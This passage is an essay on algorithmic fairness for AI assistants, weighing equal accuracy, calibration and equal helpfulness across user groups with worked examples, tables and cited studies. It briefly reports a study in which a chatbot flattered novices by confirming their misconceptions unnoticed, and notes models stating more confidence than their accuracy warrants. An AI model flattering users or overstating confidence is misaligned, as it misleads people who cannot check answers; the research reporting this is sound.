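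Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They hold that fairness depends on how a model's use affects outcomes and is not an inherent property of the model. That standard is reasonable for a risk score used in one kind of court hearing. It is harder to apply to an assistant, because its developer rarely knows what a user will do with an answer about, say, Nigeria's fertility rate. Judging the answers themselves may be the only practical option.

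The principle does not require equal accuracy, however, because it protects only disadvantaged groups and permits gaps that would be disproportionately burdensome for a developer to close. Lazar and Stone consider an injustice more serious when the shortfall is more avoidable, when its cause is more objectionable and when the organization behind the model is more powerful. If a large company could add Nigeria's published statistics to its training data but does not, the injustice is more serious because the company is powerful and could have avoided the shortfall. A gap with an innocent statistical cause is less unjust. A developer cannot satisfy the principle by making answers worse for advantaged users, because the answers for everyone else could still be improved just as much.

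Unequal performance may not be all that makes an algorithm unjust. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that each track crime patterns and distribute harm unevenly across demographic groups. It argues that no prevailing theory, including predictive justice, fully explains why they seem morally different.

### Users who cannot check an answer

False answers are most dangerous to people who cannot recognize them. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they already knew. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that people often ask about obscure subjects because they lack the knowledge to check the answer. Models also make more mistakes on rarer facts, but their confidence doesn't fall to match, so their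 tone gives little warning. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that a user may rely on a false answer about an illness or a legal problem, and that even an assistant that cites its sources may misrepresent them.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) gave novices complex problems to solve with one of two chatbots. One tended to confirm their misconceptions, while the other corrected them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the first chatbot and 3% of those with the second. Yet 71% of participants did not notice the flattery, and the two chatbots received similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability.

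This argument supports giving a group higher accuracy, not just equal accuracy, if it spots fewer errors. Suppose an assistant gives each of two groups 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. If one group spots 6 of them and the other spots 2, the first is left with 4 false beliefs and the second with 8. Because the second group spots only one error in five, the assistant would have to give it 5 wrong answers instead of 10, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95%, to leave both groups with 4 false beliefs. The argument also gives a developer a reason to withhold doubtful answers from people who cannot check them, though withholding answers would not raise accuracy.

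### Three ways to close a gap

In the previous section's worked example, the assistant gets 86 of group A's 100 questions right and 68 of group B's. The developer could close the gap by adding training data that makes 40 of group B's hard questions easy. The gap would also close if the assistant withheld its answers to 50 of those hard questions, or if it gave group A wrong answers to 18 questions it would otherwise get right.

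| | Group A: right / wrong / withheld | Group B: right / wrong / withheld | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 86 / 14 / 0 | 68 / 32 / 0 | 86% and 68% |
| Better data for group B | 86 / 14 / 0 | 86 / 14 / 0 | 86% for both |
| More abstention for group B | 86 / 14 / 0 | 43 / 7 / 50 | 86% for both |
| Spoiled answers for group A | 68 / 32 / 0 | 68 / 32 / 0 | 68% for both |

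A tester who saw only the answers given would find no gap in any of the three altered designs. Strictly, abstention equalizes truthfulness but does not change accuracy: if the tester made the assistant answer everything, group B's accuracy would still be 68%. But that test would not distinguish better data from spoiled answers, a form of levelling down. Someone who favours better data must appeal to something besides equality, such as the value of true answers.

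Some fairness methods come close to deliberately making answers worse. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) criticize methods that randomize some predictions to equalize errors, including the one by Pleiss and colleagues described earlier. They consider such methods ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

### Bias, variance and noise

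Chen and colleagues recommend finding out where a model's errors come from before trying to equalize them. Imagine that a developer trains a model many times, each time on a different sample of the same size from the same source. For a yes-or-no question, the main prediction is the answer that most of these versions give. The optimal prediction is the best answer that anyone could give from the information in the question. The errors then have three sources:

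- Noise is the error that remains in the optimal prediction, because the information given does not settle the answer.
- Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the optimal one.
- Variance is the error that arises when individual versions depart from the main prediction.

Chen and colleagues prove that a group's average error is the sum of these parts, so that

gap in error = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance.

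For yes-or-no questions, the sum needs a correction where the sources overlap. For example, when most versions are mistaken, variance reduces error because a version that differs from the majority gives the better answer.

Suppose that groups A and B ask yes-or-no questions and that each question has at most one source of error. On 24 of group B's questions, the user leaves out a detail, such as a patient's age, so even the best possible answer is right only three times in four, which produces 6 errors on average. On another 12, every version of the assistant makes the same mistake. On another 35, 40% of versions are wrong, which adds 14 errors on average. Group A has 16 questions of the first kind, 6 of the second and 10 of the third.

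| Wrong answers per 100 questions | Group A | Group B | Gap | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 6 | 2 | Asking the user for the missing detail |
| Bias | 6 | 12 | 6 | A more flexible model or a new kind of data |
| Variance | 4 | 14 | 10 | More data of the same kind |
| Total | 14 | 32 | 18 | |

With unlimited data from the same source, variance would disappear and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 8. If the developer also eliminated bias, the gap would shrink to 2. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected error unless the developer gathers extra information or adds bias or variance. To close the remaining gap, the developer would have to ask group B's users for more details or make the assistant worse for group A.

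More data helped more in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments than in others. In one, a model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The share of high earners it missed differed between men and women, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced that gap by 40%. But Chen and colleagues estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in that error, and about 8 points in the share of lower earners wrongly classed as high earners. In another experiment, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its average squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, and the results suggested that more data on the less represented gender might close the gap.

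For an assistant, noise should be close to zero on a clear factual question with a published answer. For example, the wording of a question about Nigeria's 2024 fertility rate determines the answer, so the shortfall in accuracy on such questions must come almost entirely from bias and variance. More text of the usual kind may not help if it rarely contains Nigerian statistics, and the developer then has to find the missing tables. Noise, bias and variance are harder to separate for questions about symptoms or legal disputes. Chen and colleagues warn that noise and bias are difficult to estimate when inputs are complex, as ordinary language is.

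### Unequally hard questions

A critic can object that equal overall accuracy is not equal treatment when one group asks harder questions. The assistant in the worked example is already equally accurate for both groups at each level of difficulty. To raise group B's accuracy to 86% without changing group A's, a developer could make the assistant 80% accurate on hard questions from group B but leave it 50% accurate when group A asks the same questions. The groups' overall accuracy would then match, but a person's chance of a true answer would depend directly on group membership, which is what supporters of the view want to prevent.

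If the developer instead raised accuracy on hard questions to 80% for everyone, group A would get 92% right and group B 86%. Both groups would get more accurate answers, but a 6-point gap would remain because group B asks more hard questions. Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about predictive models in general. They examined several ways groups can differ and found that the best possible predictor did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. So a gap does not prove that a developer has neglected anyone.

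Defenders of equal accuracy reply that how hard a question is for a model depends largely on what data its developers collected. Training adjusts a model slightly each time a fact appears, and Badhe and colleagues cite research showing that models answer questions about common facts better than questions about rare ones. Ziems and colleagues trace poor service for marginalized groups to choices at several stages, including which web pages developers collect and which they filter out as low quality. These choices tend to favour native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. The amount of online text in a language is also a poor measure of how many people need it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) calls the mismatch between a language's vitality among its speakers and its digital presence a source of injustice.

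The reply is convincing for Nigeria's fertility rate, which is given plainly in the survey report. It is weaker for facts that exist only in scattered or private records. Badhe and colleagues note that each rarer fact takes more resources to learn, and that models are most likely to leak rare training examples word for word, which endangers privacy. Letting an assistant search for documents saves some of these resources, although search systems can favour popular material too. The reply fails when nobody knows the answer, because a developer cannot collect findings that do not exist. Kurtulmuş and Irzık describe such a gap in research on tropical diseases, which is neglected because these diseases mainly affect poor people.

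### Overall accuracy or accuracy at equal difficulty

A developer could respond by equalizing accuracy on equally difficult questions. To make such comparisons, Pfohl and colleagues weight the results for the whole population so that its mixture of cases matches one group's, then compare the weighted figure with that group's own result. In the worked example, weighting the results to match group B's mixture of easy and hard questions gives 68%, the same as group B's accuracy, so the 18-point gap disappears.

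But the comparison can hide the problem that defenders of equal accuracy care about. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish unavoidable errors from errors that occur because the model fits a group's cases badly, for instance because the training data included too few of them. If an assistant knows little about Nigeria, it will answer questions about Nigeria equally badly whoever asks. Comparing users only on questions about the same country would then show no gap, even though Nigerians, who ask most of the questions about Nigeria, would still get worse answers overall. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a partial remedy, a method that separates the performance loss due to harder but familiar cases from the loss due to cases that were rare or absent in training.

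The result also depends on how the developer measures difficulty. If "hard" means "hard for this model", the comparison removes much of the gap by definition. Matching questions by exact wording has the same problem when groups use different languages, because Yorùbá questions would be compared only with other Yorùbá questions. A more useful measure is the difficulty for a competent person with access to public sources. By that standard, the fertility rates of Nigeria and Britain are about equally easy to find, so the 29-point gap between the English questions about the two countries still counts against the assistant.

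Equal accuracy at equal human difficulty is therefore a better ideal of equal treatment than equal overall accuracy. It does not require a developer to answer the same question better for one group than for another, and it does not excuse gaps in the data the developer chose to collect. Overall accuracy is still the better measure of what users receive. A patient with a neglected disease gets worse answers than one with a well-studied disease, even if the assistant makes perfect use of everything doctors know. That patient has reason to complain about how society funds research, but not about the assistant.

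## The view that calibration comes first

People who put calibration first want "I am 80% sure" to mean the same thing for every user. They reason that users act on what an assistant tells them, and can allow for its error rate only if they know it.

Suppose that a user gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one. If p is the chance that the answer is right, acting on it gains p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Suppose also that the assistant reports 0.8 confidence to two groups but is right 80% of the time for one and 60% for the other. Users in both groups act, because 0.8 is above the threshold. The first group gains an average of 0.2 points per answer and the second loses 0.6. If the second group knew that these answers were right only 60% of the time for them, they would ignore them and lose nothing.

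In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) make a similar argument about a film recommender. Ann and Bob each see a score that they take to be the probability of enjoying a film. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it −1 and skipping it 0, so they should watch whenever the probability is above one half. Ann's scores are calibrated. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she gains 0.25 per film on average, and no other rule does better. Bob's scores are not calibrated, so he watches some films he will probably dislike and skips others he would probably enjoy. Loi and Heitz conclude that if the system serves all women as it serves Ann and all men as it serves Bob, it discriminates against men.

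Equal error rates would not solve Bob's problem. Suppose the scores lead equal shares of men and women to watch films they should have skipped, but the men's chance of enjoying those films is about 0.1 and the women's about 0.4. Each mistake then leaves the men worse off by 0.8 on average and the women by 0.2.

Miscalibration is harmless if it never changes a decision, as when a viewer would watch a film whether its score was 0.9 or 0.7. But Loi and Heitz point out that people with different alternatives need different thresholds. A curious reader may accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a patient checking a dose may want 99%. A developer rarely knows these thresholds, but calibrated confidence works for all of them.

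### How well current models meet the demand

For ordinary predictive models, calibration within groups may be an easy standard to meet. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, showed that in many settings training produces it without special effort. Language models often fall short of it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration should become a primary target of training and evaluation. They attribute overconfidence partly to right-or-wrong grading, which rewards a lucky guess but not admitting uncertainty. They note that in the original study of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy.

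The gap also varies by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight model families in more than 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and the rest. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared seven languages on multiple-choice questions and found that models were best calibrated in English by every measure of confidence they used. Models' stated numerical confidence was less well calibrated than their internal probabilities or verbal hedges.

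Users may also interpret verbal hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of certainty in each of seven languages, then asked native speakers how likely the model seemed to think each answer was right. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher probabilities than speakers of the other five languages, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain answers the lowest probabilities. Only seven to ten people per language passed the team's checks, and the phrases differed between languages, so some of the variation may come from what GPT-5 mini wrote. Still, a developer who turns a model's internal confidence of 0.8 into a stock phrase cannot assume that users in every country will read it as 0.8.

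### Coins and rooms

The best-known philosophical defence of calibration works by elimination. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. Fairness does not require a criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate, so the argument needs only one example of a perfectly fair algorithm that violates the other ten.

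In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The room doesn't affect the score, the label is the only relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that the algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room.

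Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
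| People who get tails but had a prediction of heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| People who get heads but had a prediction of tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Predictions that are wrong | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| People with a prediction of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Each row corresponds to a criterion that requires the two rooms to match, and the algorithm violates all of them. It also violates two criteria that compare ratios of these figures. The impossibility theorem for calibration and balance applies only when base rates differ, but here balance fails even though the base rates are equal. Calibration cannot fail, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of landing heads in either room.

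Hedden adds a positive reason to think that fairness requires calibration, since surviving this test does not prove it. Without calibration, the same score would count as different evidence depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and allows that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness.

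### Equal false positive rates

Long argues specifically against equal false positive rates, the standard that ProPublica used against COMPAS. For example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 (10%) get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

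Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that nobody has a complaint of unfairness between groups if the inequality gives no one a reason to prefer being in the other group.

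Miscalibration does give people such a reason. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and a judge who does not know this detains everyone who scores an 8. The effect is the same as using calibrated scores and setting a lower threshold for black defendants.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which an assistant asserts 29% of its wrong answers to group A and 6% to group B. In each group, 5% of the answers it gives are false, so it is not unfair to group A by Long's test. But passing the test does not justify every gap in accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues found that models were much less accurate in Yorùbá than in English on the same questions. A person who can ask only in Yorùbá has reason to wish they could ask in English, even if the models are perfectly calibrated in both languages. Long accepts that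 a calibrated procedure can still expose people to more error than necessary.

### Objections to the coin example

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that a coin's label can come from tossing that coin many times, whereas a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant and count the rearrests. A risk score has to rely on how similar people behaved. The paper argues that relying on other people's behavior conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual, although other considerations can outweigh that right. Fairness might therefore require more of such predictions than of coin labels, including equal error rates. Hertweck (2023), summarizing the paper, explains that it accepts Hedden's argument as correct but disputes its relevance to most machine learning.

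Hedden has a partial answer. If the people a calibrated risk score describes are assigned to rooms at random, the other criteria may fail, but the score is still not unfair to anyone because of their room. This holds for any calibrated score, including one based on other people's records. The answer works for arbitrary rooms but is less convincing for race, which affects people's records and has been a basis of oppression, as Hedden acknowledges.

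Loi and Heitz also describe a case in which fairness does not require calibration. A judge grants parole to prisoners classed as low risk and denies it to those classed as high risk. Suppose the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge can set different thresholds for men and women so that those who would not have reoffended are equally likely to be kept in prison, whatever their sex. "High risk" then generally means a different probability of reoffending for each sex, but neither sex suffers more from the mistakes. Unlike users of the film recommender, the prisoners do not use the scores to make their own decisions, and this difference is crucial.

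Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, likewise argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as enough to show unfair bias. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose replacing calibration with Spanning, a weaker condition that calibration implies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates in non-trivial cases.

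Another objection is to the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups. In one example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk among both black and white people, and among both 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but to 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a score of 8. Her risk is 80% based on her race or age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three.

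Choosing which group to use is known in philosophy as the reference class problem. Calibrating a score by race does not solve it. A developer also cannot calibrate an imperfect score within every possible group, because one of those groups consists of exactly the cases the score gets wrong.

### From people to answers

Most of the coin argument still works if questions replace people and "the assistant's answer is right" replaces "heads". An assistant's confidence can be fair to users even if its average confidence in right answers differs between groups, because one group may ask more questions whose answers are uncertain.

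The objection by Viganò and colleagues is much weaker when applied to an assistant's confidence in its answers. They acknowledge that the difference between individual and group data does not matter morally when the decision concerns coins. Likewise, if an assistant is 80% confident in an answer because 80% of its similar answers were right, it is not judging a person by other people's behaviour. The objection becomes relevant again if the confidence depends on who is asking.

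Loi and Heitz's film example fits an assistant that displays its confidence, because users make their own decisions with that information. An assistant that silently withholds doubtful answers is more like Loi and Heitz's judge, because the developer has already decided which answers users will see. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much to users as the calibration of the hidden score.

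In Hedden's example, people receive coins at random and the algorithm only reads the labels. That random distribution does not carry over to an assistant, because its developer influences both the chance that an answer is right and the confidence attached to it. If the assistant has a 20% chance of answering a question about Nigerian statistics correctly, a confidence of 0.2 is an accurate label, but the developer could have raised that chance. The argument can therefore show that the assistant's confidence is fair without showing that its accuracy is.

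### Calibrated but uninformative confidence

The main weakness of calibration is that an assistant can satisfy it while giving users almost no help in deciding which answers to trust. The assistant in the worked example would be perfectly calibrated within both groups if it reported a confidence of 0.86 for every answer to group A and 0.68 for every answer to group B.

The table shows what users would gain or lose over 100 questions. As before, they gain 1 by acting on a right answer, lose 3 by acting on a wrong one, and act only when the reported confidence is above 0.75.

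| Confidence reported | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on easy questions, 0.5 on hard ones | 64 | 32 |
| 0.86 to group A, 0.68 to group B | 44 | 0 |
| 0.77 to everyone | 44 | −28 |

In the first design, group B acts on the 40 easy answers, of which 38 are right and 2 wrong, for a total of 38 − 6 = 32. In the second, it acts on none. In the third, it acts on all 100 and loses 28, because 0.77 is too high for this group. Calibration within groups prevents that loss but does not guarantee the gain of 32, since the first two designs are both calibrated and group B benefits only from the first.

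In a footnote, Hedden discusses a related case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all coins in room A have a 10% chance of landing heads and all those in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated algorithm must then use people's rooms to score them. Hedden is inclined to allow this, even though the algorithm is no longer blind to group membership. That is reasonable when every coin in a room is alike, but group B's questions vary in difficulty. If a member of group B asks an easy question, the assistant would report 0.68 for an answer that is 95% likely to be right, and it would report 0.86 if a member of group A asked the same question.

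### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a partial remedy. It requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once, and the groups can be sets of answers as well as sets of users. For example, a developer might require calibrated confidence on questions in Hausa, on questions about medicine and on questions about Nigeria.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a standard algorithm that needs a set of answers already marked as right or wrong and an initial confidence for each.

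1. For each group and confidence level, compare the reported confidence with the actual accuracy.
2. Find the group and level with the largest value of (gap)² × (share of all answers affected).
3. Replace the confidence on those answers with their actual accuracy.
4. Repeat until the calibration error in every group is within a chosen limit.

Each correction reduces the overall squared error by the value calculated in step 2. Suppose the assistant in the worked example starts by reporting 0.77 for everything. If the only groups are A and B, the algorithm arrives at 0.86 and 0.68, which is the uninformative design described above. The squared error falls only from 0.177 to 0.169.

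Now suppose the developer adds easy questions and hard questions as groups. The most valuable correction lowers confidence to 0.5 on the hard questions, which make up 40% of the total and have a gap of 0.27. The next correction raises confidence on the easy questions to 0.95. The assistant is then calibrated in all four groups, and its squared error is 0.129. So multicalibration can make confidence more useful, but only if the developer chooses groups that reveal which answers are likely to be wrong.

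It also protects small groups less. In the definition Fedorova and colleagues use, the permitted squared calibration error is a constant divided by the group's share of all answers. If the limit allows a typical error of 4.5 percentage points in a group that accounts for half the answers, it allows about 32 points in a group that accounts for 1%. A developer who wants a meaningful guarantee for speakers of a less common language has to set a much stricter limit or give that group more weight.

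### Hallucination scores

In October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues tested multicalibration on scores that estimate whether a language model's answer is free of hallucination. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and two kinds of groups, one based on the topic of the question and the other on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A second language model labelled each chain of thought by answering questions such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently.

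They added the reasoning groups because errors within a topic can cancel out. Among answers about computer security with a topic-calibrated confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores appeared well calibrated. But only 50.0% of answers were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

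The next table gives the squared error on answers that the team did not use to fit the corrections. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, and TriviaQA and PopQA are sets of factual questions.

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Calibrated over all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibrated by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
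| Multicalibrated by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Multicalibrated by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary calibration produced most of the improvement. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups reduced the remaining error by 4.5–15.0%, while calibration within topics stayed about as good. The reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics compared with ordinary calibration, even though the algorithm had no access to topic labels. A developer might similarly be able to improve calibration for different user groups without knowing who is asking, but the study did not test this.

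The method needs marked answers to questions like those users will ask. Fedorova and colleagues warn that corrections fitted to trivia questions may fail on political ones, although corrections based on reasoning transferred fairly well between their benchmarks. Suitable data may be hardest to collect for the groups that an assistant already serves worst.

Hu argues that multicalibration only approaches a solution to the reference class problem, because an imperfect score remains miscalibrated in some groups the developer did not include. Multicalibration also does not change the answers. If a correction keeps a group's answers in the same order of confidence, the assistant can still answer only the same share of that group's questions at a given error rate. Users who ask about Nigerian statistics might learn that an answer has a 20% chance of being right and not rely on it, but they would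 still have to find the correct figure elsewhere.

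## The view that equal helpfulness comes first

People who put helpfulness first value true answers for what users can do with them. They want developers to compare how much an assistant helps each group, as well as how often it is right for each group.

Suppose a demographer and a student each ask an AI assistant for Nigeria's fertility rate, and both get the right figure. The assistant is equally accurate for both, but the demographer already knew the figure, so only the student learned anything. If the assistant had given the figure only in a technical table that the student couldn't read, it would have been just as accurate but helped neither of them.

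The economist Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, made a similar objection to theories of justice that compare people by the goods they have, such as income. A disabled person may need more income than others to move about, so equal incomes can leave people with unequal abilities to do basic things. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in judging people's advantages by their goods instead of by what the goods do for them. Mudd and Bobadilla, in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, extend the criticism to knowledge. They argue that schools, libraries and internet access are of little value to people whose poverty gives them few opportunities to use them.

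Sen also rejected happiness as the only measure. A disabled person with a cheerful temperament may be as content as anyone else and still need help getting around. User ratings of assistants have the same weakness, as Bo found with the flattering chatbot.

### Four measures of helpfulness

A developer could measure helpfulness in at least four ways:

- The share answered counts every answer given, right or wrong.
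- The share of answerable questions answered counts only the questions that the assistant would get right if it answered them.
- The gain measures the improvement over what the user already knew.
- Final knowledge is how many questions the user gets right in the end, with or without the assistant's help.

These measures can produce different results for the same assistant. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.9, 95% of the answers given to each group are right. Suppose that without help, A's members would get 70% of their questions right and B's members 40%, whether the questions are easy or hard for the assistant. Suppose also that they adopt every answer they receive and rely on their own knowledge when the assistant doesn't answer.

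| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 80% | 40% |
| Share of answerable questions answered | 88% | 56% |
| Gain per 100 questions | 20 | 22 |
| Final knowledge per 100 questions | 90 | 62 |

The assistant answers 80 questions for group A and raises the number that group gets right from 56 to 76. It answers only 40 for group B but raises the number that group gets right from 16 to 38, a slightly larger gain. Group B still ends up 28 points behind in final knowledge.

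### Equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a criterion called equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender satisfies it if people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one, whichever group they belong to. An assistant satisfies it if, of the questions it could answer correctly, it answers the same share for each group. They also defined a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which adds the same requirement for wrong answers and amounts to the equal error rates discussed earlier.

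Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because a developer can set a different threshold for each group. To raise group B's share from 56% to group A's 88%, the assistant would have to answer about 44 of group B's 60 hard questions. Group B would then get 60 right answers instead of 38, but also 24 wrong ones instead of 2. Its final knowledge would rise only from 62 to about 66, because its members already knew 40% of the answers to the hard questions and the assistant gets only half of them right. If members acted on everything the assistant told them, they would lose 12 points instead of gaining 32, using the earlier payoffs (1 point gained for a right answer, 3 lost for a wrong one).

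Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This is plausible for a lender, who loses money on bad loans after lowering the threshold for approval. A developer who lowers an assistant's threshold for answering has less reason to collect better data, because the extra falsehoods mostly harm users.

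The criterion also depends on what "answerable" means. If it means questions the assistant can answer correctly, an assistant that can do so for only 20 of 100 questions about Nigeria would score 100% by answering those 20. A developer could instead use the human standard of difficulty described earlier. If a competent person could answer all the questions in the worked example from public sources, the assistant correctly answers 76% of group A's answerable questions and 38% of group B's.

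### The balance between errors

An assistant can fail a user by asserting a wrong answer or by withholding a right one. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that the balance between two such errors matters because what people should do depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on what they believe. A paediatrician recommended rabies injections for a baby after someone found a bat in the house. The baby was very unlikely to have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

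Hellman concludes that equal predictive accuracy, which is close to calibration within groups, is relevant to what people should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat people. For an assistant, the argument applies mainly when the developer chooses a threshold, since users who see calibrated confidence levels can weigh the consequences themselves.

Hellman therefore recommends comparing the ratio of the two error rates across groups. In the worked example, for group A the share of wrong answers asserted is about 2.5 times the share of right answers withheld, while for group B it is 0.14 times. These ratios suggest that the developer considers falsehoods much worse when group B hears them.

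But the developer used the same threshold for both groups, so it weighed the errors identically. The ratios differ because group B asks more hard questions. Hellman acknowledges this problem and treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. The cause may be inaccurate data, or an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice. For example, if black students left school early because their schools were worse, an algorithm that treats leaving early as a sign of future crime makes that injustice a reason for further harm. An assistant might also compound an injustice if it withholds answers from speakers of a language because governments once kept that language out of schools and print.

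### The arithmetic of prior knowledge

If an assistant answers every question with 80% accuracy for both groups, and everyone adopts its answers, the group with less prior knowledge gains more. Group A goes from 70 right answers to 80, a gain of 10 points, and group B goes from 40 to 80, a gain of 40.

If the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to what users know, it corrects 24 of the 30 answers that group A's members would have got wrong but talks them out of 14 of the 70 they would have got right, leaving a small net gain. Group B gains 48 right answers and loses 8. If the assistant were only 60% accurate for both groups, group A would end up 10 points worse off than without it, while group B would still gain 20 points.

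When everyone adopts every answer, a group's gain is the assistant's accuracy minus the group's prior knowledge. Equal gains therefore require accuracy to be 30 points higher for group A than for group B. If accuracy for group B stays at 80%, group A would need 110%, which is impossible. Even with perfect answers for group A, the developer would have to lower accuracy for group B, the group that knows less, to 70% or below.

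Now suppose that users know which answers they lack and ask only those questions. Group A asks 30 of its 100 questions and gets 24 right answers, while group B asks 60 and gets 48. Equal gains would now require the assistant to be twice as accurate for group A as for group B, whereas equal final knowledge would require it to be more accurate for group B.

| Use of the assistant | Accuracy for A and B | Gains of A and B | Final knowledge of A and B |
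|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt every answer | 80% and 80% | 10 and 40 | 80 and 80 |
| Adopt every answer | 95% and 65% | 25 and 25 | 95 and 65 |
| Ask only what they do not know | 80% and 80% | 24 and 48 | 94 and 88 |
| Ask only what they do not know | 80% and 40% | 24 and 24 | 94 and 64 |
| Ask only what they do not know | 80% and 90% | 24 and 54 | 94 and 94 |

No row can have both equal gains and equal final knowledge, because final knowledge is prior knowledge plus gain, however people use the assistant. Equal gains leave the original 30-point gap in place, and equal final knowledge requires group B to gain 30 points more. Both can hold only if the groups start with equal knowledge.

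### A conflict that calibration cannot remove

This conflict is separate from the impossibility theorems. Those theorems concern confidence, and under them calibration and balance could both hold here because the assistant is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose its confidence is also perfect, so that it gives its 80 right answers and withholds its 20 wrong ones. Users then rely on their own knowledge for the other 20 questions, where group A gets 14 right and group B gets 8. Final knowledge is 94 for group A and 88 for group B, so the gains are 24 and 48, the same as when users ask only what they do not know. Even if the assistant answered every question correctly, the gains would be 30 and 60.

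Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, proved a related theorem about public services. They compare each person's outcome with the worst and the best that any available service would give that person. They call the gain over the worst outcome improvement and the shortfall from the best one regret. For any way of assigning services,

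difference in improvement + difference in regret = difference in room to gain,

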